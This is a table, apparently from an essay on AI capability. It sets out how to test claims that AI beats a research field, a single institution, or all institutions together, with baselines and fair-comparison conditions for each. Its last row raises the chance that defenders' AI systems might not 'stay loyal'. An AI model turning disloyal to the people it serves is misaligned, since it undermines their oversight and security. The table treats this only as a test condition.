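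| AI beats a field's union score | Everything that the field's members solve separately | The same open problems from the same starting date, with failures published |
| AI outperforms one institution at its own work | A comparable institution over several years | Similar starting money, legal powers and access to experiments, with each side choosing its own problems |
| AI outmatches all institutions together while they use AI | No full control group exists, but all-AI firms competing with human-led firms that use AI, and security exercises with AI on both sides, would test parts of the claim | Equally capable AI on both sides, and a check on whether the defenders' systems stay loyal |
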